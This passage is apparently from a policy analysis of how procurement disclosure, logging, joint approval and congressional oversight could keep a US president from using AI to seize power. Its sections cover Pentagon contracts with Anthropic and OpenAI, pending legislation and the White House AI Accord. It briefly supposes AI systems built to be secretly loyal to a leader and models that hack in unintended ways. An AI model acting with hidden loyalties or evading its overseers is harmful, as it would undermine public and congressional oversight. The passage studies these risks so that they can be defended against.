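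Published contracts would also settle some factual disputes. On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic forbade the use of its software for battlefield management and weapons development, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions are much wider than the two that Anthropic says it kept. He may have been describing the company's standard terms or an earlier stage of the talks, which anyone with the successive drafts could check.

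OpenAI's position is just as hard to assess from outside. In July the company said that its Pentagon contracts allow no mass domestic surveillance, no direction of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits sound at least as strict as the ones that led the department to exclude Anthropic. The department may have treated the two companies differently, or OpenAI's contracts may contain definitions and exceptions that weaken its limits. Congress should know which before it decides whether suppliers' own limits offer any protection.

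Disclosure would not have removed Hegseth's legal power to exclude a supplier, and he might have used it anyway. Disclosure could even have made a compromise harder. Judge Lin found that the department had acted partly from "a desire to make a public example" of Anthropic, so publicity may have helped cause the designation, though the appeals court found no connection with the company's public advocacy. If the law required every contract to be public, a company would at least not have to choose between staying silent and appearing to campaign against its customer.

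Contracts also don't show what officials do. The Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker. Published terms could have shown what the department had agreed to, but checking whether it complied would require logs.

### The AI Guardrails Act

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act on 17 March, two weeks after the designation. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) describes three prohibitions for the Department of Defense. MeriTalk reported that the bill would bar the department from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, using AI for domestic mass surveillance, and using autonomous weapons to kill without a human's authorisation.

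Such a law would change what existing contracts allow. Because no federal statute sets out permissible uses of AI, a clause allowing "any lawful use" currently allows nearly everything. If Congress banned AI-assisted mass surveillance, the same clause would exclude it, and no company would have to insist on that limit on its own.

The Pentagon responded that it already complies. In a statement reproduced by Newswav, a spokesman said the department has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the bill would prevent little that the department wants to do. But the executive can rewrite its own policies. On 5 June President Trump told the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, according to Small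 Wars Journal (2026).

Congress has not passed Slotkin's bill on its own. The Senate Armed Services Committee put related limits into its defence bill in June, but it took most of the wording from a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, along with parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The Arms Control Association found the result less specific about domestic surveillance than Slotkin's bill. Slotkin told NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* that she took the guardrails in the bill's base text as a sign of bipartisan agreement. Negotiators still had not released the final bill in early December, but Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that people close to the talks expected it within days.

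### The purchasing rules now in force

Three memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget govern how civilian agencies buy and use AI. M-25-21, issued in April 2025, requires agencies to publish yearly lists of their AI uses, which make up the federal inventory. Agencies must also test high-impact systems, assess the systems' effects and maintain human oversight of them. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these precautions, but the agency must publish a summary of each waiver and its justification.

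M-25-22, issued the same day, covers purchasing. Agencies must seek contracts that make prices clear and let them move their data and models to another supplier. They must also stop suppliers from using non-public government data to train commercial models without explicit consent. These terms reduce dependence on one company. The memorandum also creates a shared store of purchasing tools, but it is for executive agencies, not Congress or the public.

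Memorandum M-26-04, issued in December 2025, implements an order by President Trump against what he calls "woke AI". Suppliers of language models have to give the agency buying them their acceptable use policy, documents describing the model, guidance for users and a way to report problems. Agencies can ask for more, such as details of how a model was trained and what other companies changed. An auditor looking for hidden loyalties would want many of the same documents. But the memorandum is meant to make models truthful and "ideologically neutral". Because the executive decides which models comply, the rule also gives it some influence over their output.

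None of the three binds national security systems, a legal category that includes weapons, intelligence work and the command of military forces. The disclosure rules are therefore strictest for systems like benefits chatbots and don't cover the systems a general would need to seize power. A president can also replace a memorandum without Congress's approval. Congress could fix both problems by writing the best of these duties into law, with a classified version for the armed forces.

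### Evidence from ordinary procurement

In *Publicity Requirements in Public Procurement* (2014), the economists Decio Coviello and Mario Mariniello used an Italian rule for public works to study the effects of publicising more routine government purchases. Authorities had to advertise an auction in the regional official gazette and two provincial newspapers if the contract was worth at least €500,000. Below that value, they could advertise less widely.

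Contracts worth €495,000 and €505,000 are otherwise much alike, so a sudden difference in results at the threshold is probably due to the advertising. Coviello and Mariniello found that advertised auctions attracted more bidders and that winners offered larger discounts. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, gives good evidence of cause and effect, but only for contracts close to the threshold. Italy also had many building firms that could bid, whereas four companies supply frontier AI to federal agencies, and they probably hear about large contracts without newspaper advertisements.

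In *Lights on the Shadows of Public Procurement*, Monika Bauhr and colleagues (2020) compared how much information European authorities published about their contracts with how often only one company bid, using over 3.5 million government contracts from 2006 to 2015. Single bidding is a common warning sign of corruption, because an official can write a specification that only a favoured firm can meet. Contracts with more published information were less likely to have a single bidder. This link was much stronger for information published before the award, when competitors could still use it to bid or complain, than for information published afterwards.

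This evidence covers far more purchases than the Italian study but is weaker on cause and effect, since honest authorities may both publish more and attract more bidders. The effect was also modest in an earlier version, where publishing five more items was associated with a fall of roughly half a percentage point in single bidding. A single bid doesn't prove corruption either, because an agency may need something that only one company makes, which is often true of the most advanced AI.

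### From corruption to power grabs

Someone plotting a power grab wants control rather than the money that corrupt officials usually want. A president could buy a loyal AI system in an honest auction, at the lowest price, from the best of ten bidders. The purchase would improve every measure of corruption while increasing the danger of a power grab. The studies therefore don't show that open procurement prevents power grabs, and nobody has tested whether it does.

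They do show that publication can change what buyers and sellers do if a reader has a reason to act. In ordinary procurement, that reader is often a losing bidder. A clause making soldiers' robots obey the president would harm no bidder, so opposition legislators, journalists and military lawyers would have to look for it.

A single bid is also weak evidence of a plot. Suppose that one AI contract in 1,000 is part of a plot, and that 90 per cent of plot contracts have a single bidder, compared with 30 per cent of other contracts. Seeing a single bid would raise the chance that a contract is part of a plot from 0.1 per cent to only 0.3 per cent. Reviewers would learn more from the clauses on obedience and updates, which are rarer and more relevant.

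### Secrecy, delay and disclosure that nobody enforces

Governments have good reason to keep some details of military AI secret. An enemy who knew which model guided a drone, and which flaws its testers had found, could prepare an attack. The case for keeping the terms of use secret is weaker, because a foreign army learns very little from a rule that American soldiers may not use a system against Americans.

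Companies have reasonable objections too. A rival could copy training methods from a detailed model description, and because there are only four main suppliers, they could use published prices to avoid undercutting each other. Agencies could publish the total price of the contract, show the detailed price list only to auditors, and give model descriptions only to testers who sign confidentiality agreements, but a company shouldn't be able to withhold the permitted uses of its AI as a trade secret.

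Publishing terms before signing takes time and staff. If it costs $20,000 for each contract and the extra competition lowers prices by 1 per cent, publication pays for itself on contracts above $2 million. But a threshold based only on price would miss important purchases, because AI companies have offered agencies large introductory discounts. Congress should also require publication for any system that can control weapons, search personal data or change official records, whatever its price. In an emergency, an agency could sign first, as long as cleared legislators received the contract the same day.

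A more serious problem is that people may read a disclosure and do nothing. The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" was public by March, and nine months later Congress had still not settled the matter. Checks also need staff. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee wants the Pentagon's office for operational testing to confirm that autonomous weapons work as expected, while the administration's budget request would cut that office by two-thirds.

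The president can also obstruct disclosure to Congress. On 20 November President Trump ordered federal contractors and subcontractors to consult the administration before answering congressional inquiries and to withhold communications that the White House considers privileged. Companies that disobey could lose their contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026). Some confidentiality for presidential advice is normal, and presidents of both parties have claimed it. But under this order, if a legislator asks a supplier about a suspicious clause, the people who wrote the clause may learn of the question before the supplier answers it.

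Congress could make a contract for powerful AI valid only once the agency has filed the full text, including any later changes, with the Government Accountability Office. This would be better than relying on requests, because a routine filing wouldn't reveal whom Congress suspected. A president might still claim that parts of a contract were privileged, but that claim is weaker for a signed contract than for private advice. A missing filing would also be a warning sign.

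### Which disclosures pass the test

For civilian agencies, publishing AI suppliers, prices, permitted uses and powers to alter a system is probably a no-regret measure. The Italian evidence suggests that publicity can save money even when there is no threat of a power grab, although the saving may be smaller for AI. Agencies would also learn from each other's contracts. Publication lowers the risk of a power grab somewhat by exposing dangerous terms and dependence on one company. Congress could easily raise the disclosure threshold or drop a requirement that proves useless. The public and the legislature gain information, and no likely abuser gains new power as long as the executive doesn't choose what to release.

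Disclosing military purchases is closer to low-regret, for much the same reasons as with military logs, and because publicity will rarely attract another supplier of frontier AI. But it could offer more protection than disclosure by civilian agencies, because military contracts cover the weapons and surveillance tools that a plotter would want most. If Congress can require only a few disclosures from the armed forces, it should start with who can alter a system, whose orders the system obeys and who can waive the limits on its use.

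## When those in power control the safeguards

A president who can waive the limits in a contract may also be able to appoint the people who read the logs and dismiss the people whose approval he needs. He could run the safeguards himself, staff them with loyalists, suspend them in an emergency or ignore them. This is the most serious objection to logging, multi-party authorization and procurement transparency, because it applies to all three.

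### Three safeguards and one officeholder

Suppose that each measure stops 70 per cent of attempted power grabs and that the three work independently. The share of attempts that get through is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 per cent

Now suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that one officeholder can disable all three. The share rises to

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.027 = 51 per cent

Congress could respond by improving the safeguards or by moving them.

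| Arrangement | Attempts that get through |
|---|---|
| He may disable all three | 51% |
| He may disable all three, but each stops 90% of attempts | 50% |
| He may disable all three and a fourth like them | 50% |
| Three separate bodies, each with its own 50% chance of capture | 27% |
| One of the three is out of his reach | 16% |
| Two of the three are out of his reach | 5.9% |

Better safeguards hardly help while a leader can disable all of them, but putting just one beyond his control helps a lot. The 50 per cent chance that he can disable them all is an invented figure, though a much smaller chance would matter too. If the chance were only 3 per cent, 5.6 per cent of attempts would get past the safeguards, about twice as many as if he had no chance of disabling them all.

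The three safeguards also depend on each other. Reviewers rely on the contract to tell which uses are forbidden, approvers need the log to find earlier refusals, and a system may lack both logging and joint approval if the contract doesn't require them. An officeholder who controlled only the contracts could therefore weaken all three.

Those in power can disable safeguards more easily in secret. If they had to do it in public, and courts or legislators then stopped 40 per cent of the attempts that began this way, the share getting through would fall from 51 to 31 per cent.

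### Duties for companies, discretion for the White House

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page agreement is voluntary, and Trump described it as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check the monitoring, have an outside auditor assess it, and send the reports to an independent committee of its board.

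Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it sets up no common auditor or single testing method. The companies have since accepted some deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced after a meeting on 3 December that the companies would hire auditors by the end of the year and aim to have their board committees meet by 31 January. These deadlines make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, but the Accord provides no penalty for inaction.

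The four layers are also less independent than they look. A chief executive employs the internal staff and can influence the choice of auditor. The board committee is harder for him to control, unless he has enough votes to replace the directors. The Accord mainly addresses models that behave in ways their developers didn't intend, so it may not cover a model that the chief executive intended to be secretly loyal to him. None of the layers covers what officials do with a model after the government buys it.

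The government's own arrangements are harder to examine. In June, Executive Order 14409 directed officials to write a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that officials briefed a few companies in August and told them the framework would stay private. Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the text. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that on 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page document that appears to be the framework. The nonprofit had also asked which organisations the government treats as "trusted partners" and what legal authority it relies on.

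Deciding who gets a powerful model first affects the risk of a power grab, because it can create the exclusive access that Forethought warns about. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) counted roughly 100 organisations with approved access and found no published criteria for choosing them. She also describes how the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for nineteen days this summer.

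The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that companies' duties have steadily grown this year while the government has accepted no comparable limits. No law specifies when a company has broken its commitments or which agency decides. Emil Michael, a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". Cato fears that a president could punish a company for its political views and call it a safety measure.

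Cato understates companies' recourse, since Anthropic challenged its exclusion from Pentagon supply chains in two courts and won in one. But the comparison is fair, because the Accord and the framework both ask companies to disclose more, and neither is known to require the White House to disclose anything to Congress.

Supervision of the companies is also moving closer to the president. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and opened its investigation of AI companies, is a vice chair of the same task force as Michael. In October the Justice Department created its own task force. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), prosecutors should notify the new task force, when it asks, before they seek charges in AI cases. Coordination can prevent contradictory prosecutions, but it could also let a president with a loyalist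 in the right post learn early that investigators were looking at an ally.

### The case for flexibility and secrecy

At the Accord's announcement, the vice president said the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Officials say they will enforce existing laws strictly, and Ferguson warns that companies may use fears about safety to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. A voluntary agreement is also easy to revise, and the Accord's text allows that Congress might later turn the commitments into law. Letting the companies first find out which controls work is a reasonable use of option value.

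The White House gave Semafor no reason for keeping the framework private, but a columnist offered one in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. He thinks nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and that the framework's real purpose is to give the government a head start in cyber attack and defence. An enemy could use the details, and companies might be less willing to hand over an unreleased model if its flaws could become public.

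Critics accept part of this. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 groups, including Public Citizen on the left and Americans for Prosperity on the right, conceded that some portions of the framework might have to stay confidential. De Mooy thinks reviewing models before release is reasonable in principle and that some technical detail should be classified. She points out that encryption export rules long combined published thresholds with secret assessment methods.

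Officials can keep the tests secret and still disclose who gets access, how long a review may last and what law permits it. Withholding this information may even weaken the framework, because companies that officials haven't briefed may decline to take part in a process they know little about. Flexibility is useful while nobody knows which rules will work, but it would also help a president who was planning a power grab.

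### Where to put the safeguards

The legislature is the best place for most of the safeguards, because the president can't dismiss its members. From January the Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues, and they have promised many subpoenas. But neither majority is large enough to override a veto, so any new duty on the executive will probably need the president's signature. A later Congress may also be loyal to a later president, so the law should give the minority party its own access to logs and contracts.

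Even complete records of a president's AI use would do little to stop a power grab if nobody outside the White House could read them until the president had left office. In October two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked how the White House stores its exchanges with chatbots, after reports that Trump had asked xAI's Grok how Venezuelans would react to the capture of Nicolás Maduro. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* explains that they regard the exchanges as presidential records, which belong to the public but come under rules for release after a president's term ends. A White House official replied that the administration preserves all the records the law requires, according to The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), which also notes that there is no evidence that Grok determined the operation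 to seize Maduro.

Courts are better suited to settling disputes than to reviewing logs. Judges can veto a rare and dangerous action or order an agency to hand over a document, but they usually act only when someone brings a case. People can't easily challenge a decision they don't know about, so disclosure to Congress would make the courts more useful.

Inspectors general audit agencies from within, but presidents appoint many of them and can remove them. So they should send serious findings to Congress and the agency head at the same time.

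AI companies can keep copies of log fingerprints and contracts, and can testify that an agency asked them to remove a control. They shouldn't hold the only copies, because the government can threaten their business and their executives may themselves be part of the plot.

The president has no authority over an allied state. Britain's AI institute already shares results from its tests of new models with its American counterpart, as Winter and Bullock note. An ally could also hold fingerprints of American logs, which would let it expose tampering but not stop it. Its government might stay silent to protect the alliance. American secrecy could hinder even existing cooperation. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found it unclear whether the White House framework lets companies share models with foreign governments.

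These bodies can do little if the president ignores them, unless ignoring them has a consequence he doesn't control. De Mooy proposes that if the authority reviewing AI models repeatedly fails to report, its mandate should expire or return to Congress for renewal. Congress could similarly let the money for a civilian AI system run out if the Government Accountability Office stopped receiving the system's log fingerprints. This would be dangerous for weapons, since a clerical mistake could disable them during a war, so a missed report might block only new purchases.

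### Whether capacity invites abuse

All of these arrangements require a government that knows more about AI, and a government could use that knowledge against its citizens. Winter and Bullock take this objection seriously, but they argue that some kinds of capacity help a government protect people without making it equally able to threaten them. Examples include staff who can test models, laws that protect whistleblowers and duties to report risks. Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their programme because a president could abuse them. They would also let officials use only AI that follows the law, with standard tests of whether a system refuses illegal orders.

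Their distinction has held up reasonably well since they published it in April. The government used its power over exports to shut down Anthropic's models, and its testers had no such power. But test results can be used to justify a shutdown, and the public can't judge that justification if the testers aren't allowed to publish. De Mooy cites reports that, days after the June order, the administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government, to stop issuing public assessments. Winter and Bullock rely on oversight by both Congress and the White House to prevent abuse, but if the president is the one plotting a power grab, only congressional oversight would help.

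### False comfort

A modest safeguard could also do harm if people take it to mean the problem is solved. After signing the Accord, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote that it "should give people more confidence" in the technology, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If legislators share that confidence before anyone has checked the controls, they may drop better proposals.

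The better a safeguard works, the more complacency it would take to cancel its benefit. Suppose that the chance of a power grab is 10 per cent and that a safeguard removes 30 per cent of the risk, leaving 7 per cent. Complacency would cancel the benefit only if it raised the chance before the safeguard's reduction to 14.3 per cent. If the safeguard removed only 5 per cent of the risk, a rise to 10.5 per cent would cancel the benefit. If the president controlled the safeguard and it removed none of the risk, any complacency would leave the country worse off than having no safeguard.

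The Accord doesn't seem to have reassured voters much. Lau and colleagues report that, in an NBC exit poll five weeks after the signing, more than half of respondents said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. This is weak evidence, since some may have been thinking more about data centres than about power grabs.

Congress can reduce false comfort by requiring overseers to publish a safeguard's failures and gaps along with its successes. For a joint approval rule, that would include how many of the fake requests were approved.

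### Displacing stronger measures

Modest measures may also use up the time and support that stronger measures need, or give politicians an excuse to oppose the stronger ones. De Mooy fears that a review process based on White House discretion will become the permanent way of governing advanced AI. The administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping legislation in favour of self-policing, so the Accord may already be substituting for a law.

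Suppose a modest law would remove 30 per cent of the risk and a strong one 60 per cent. If Congress holds out for the strong law and has a 40 per cent chance of passing it, it removes 24 per cent of the risk on average. Passing the modest law would be better, even if that ended any chance of the strong one. If the strong law has an 80 per cent chance, holding out removes 48 per cent on average, and passing the modest law first is better only if the strong one still has more than a 60 per cent chance afterwards. Because the president can veto bills and Congress can't override him, the 40 per cent chance seems closer to the truth, at least for the next two years.

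Supporters of modest measures reply that stronger rules depend on them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) critiqued a blueprint for federal AI regulation that calls for outside audits and for conditions on government purchases. The Institute argues that the blueprint's obligations, though they read like a list, form a sequence in which the most important requirements depend on earlier steps. Winter and Bullock make a similar point about reporting. Auditors can check whether a company follows its safety plan only after it has written one, and an agency that starts collecting sensitive information in a crisis will handle it badly.

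This reply is convincing for measures that produce evidence for people outside the executive. Congress could learn from logs which agencies misuse AI, and from contracts which limits officials refuse to accept. It could then write a stricter law that addresses abuses it has found. The reply is much weaker for the Accord, because the auditors report to the companies' own boards.

Institutions also have to last long enough to be useful. According to Winter and Bullock, the companies that would have had to report under President Biden's proposed rule didn't object to the basic idea. The government still abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. A statute would have been much harder for him to remove.
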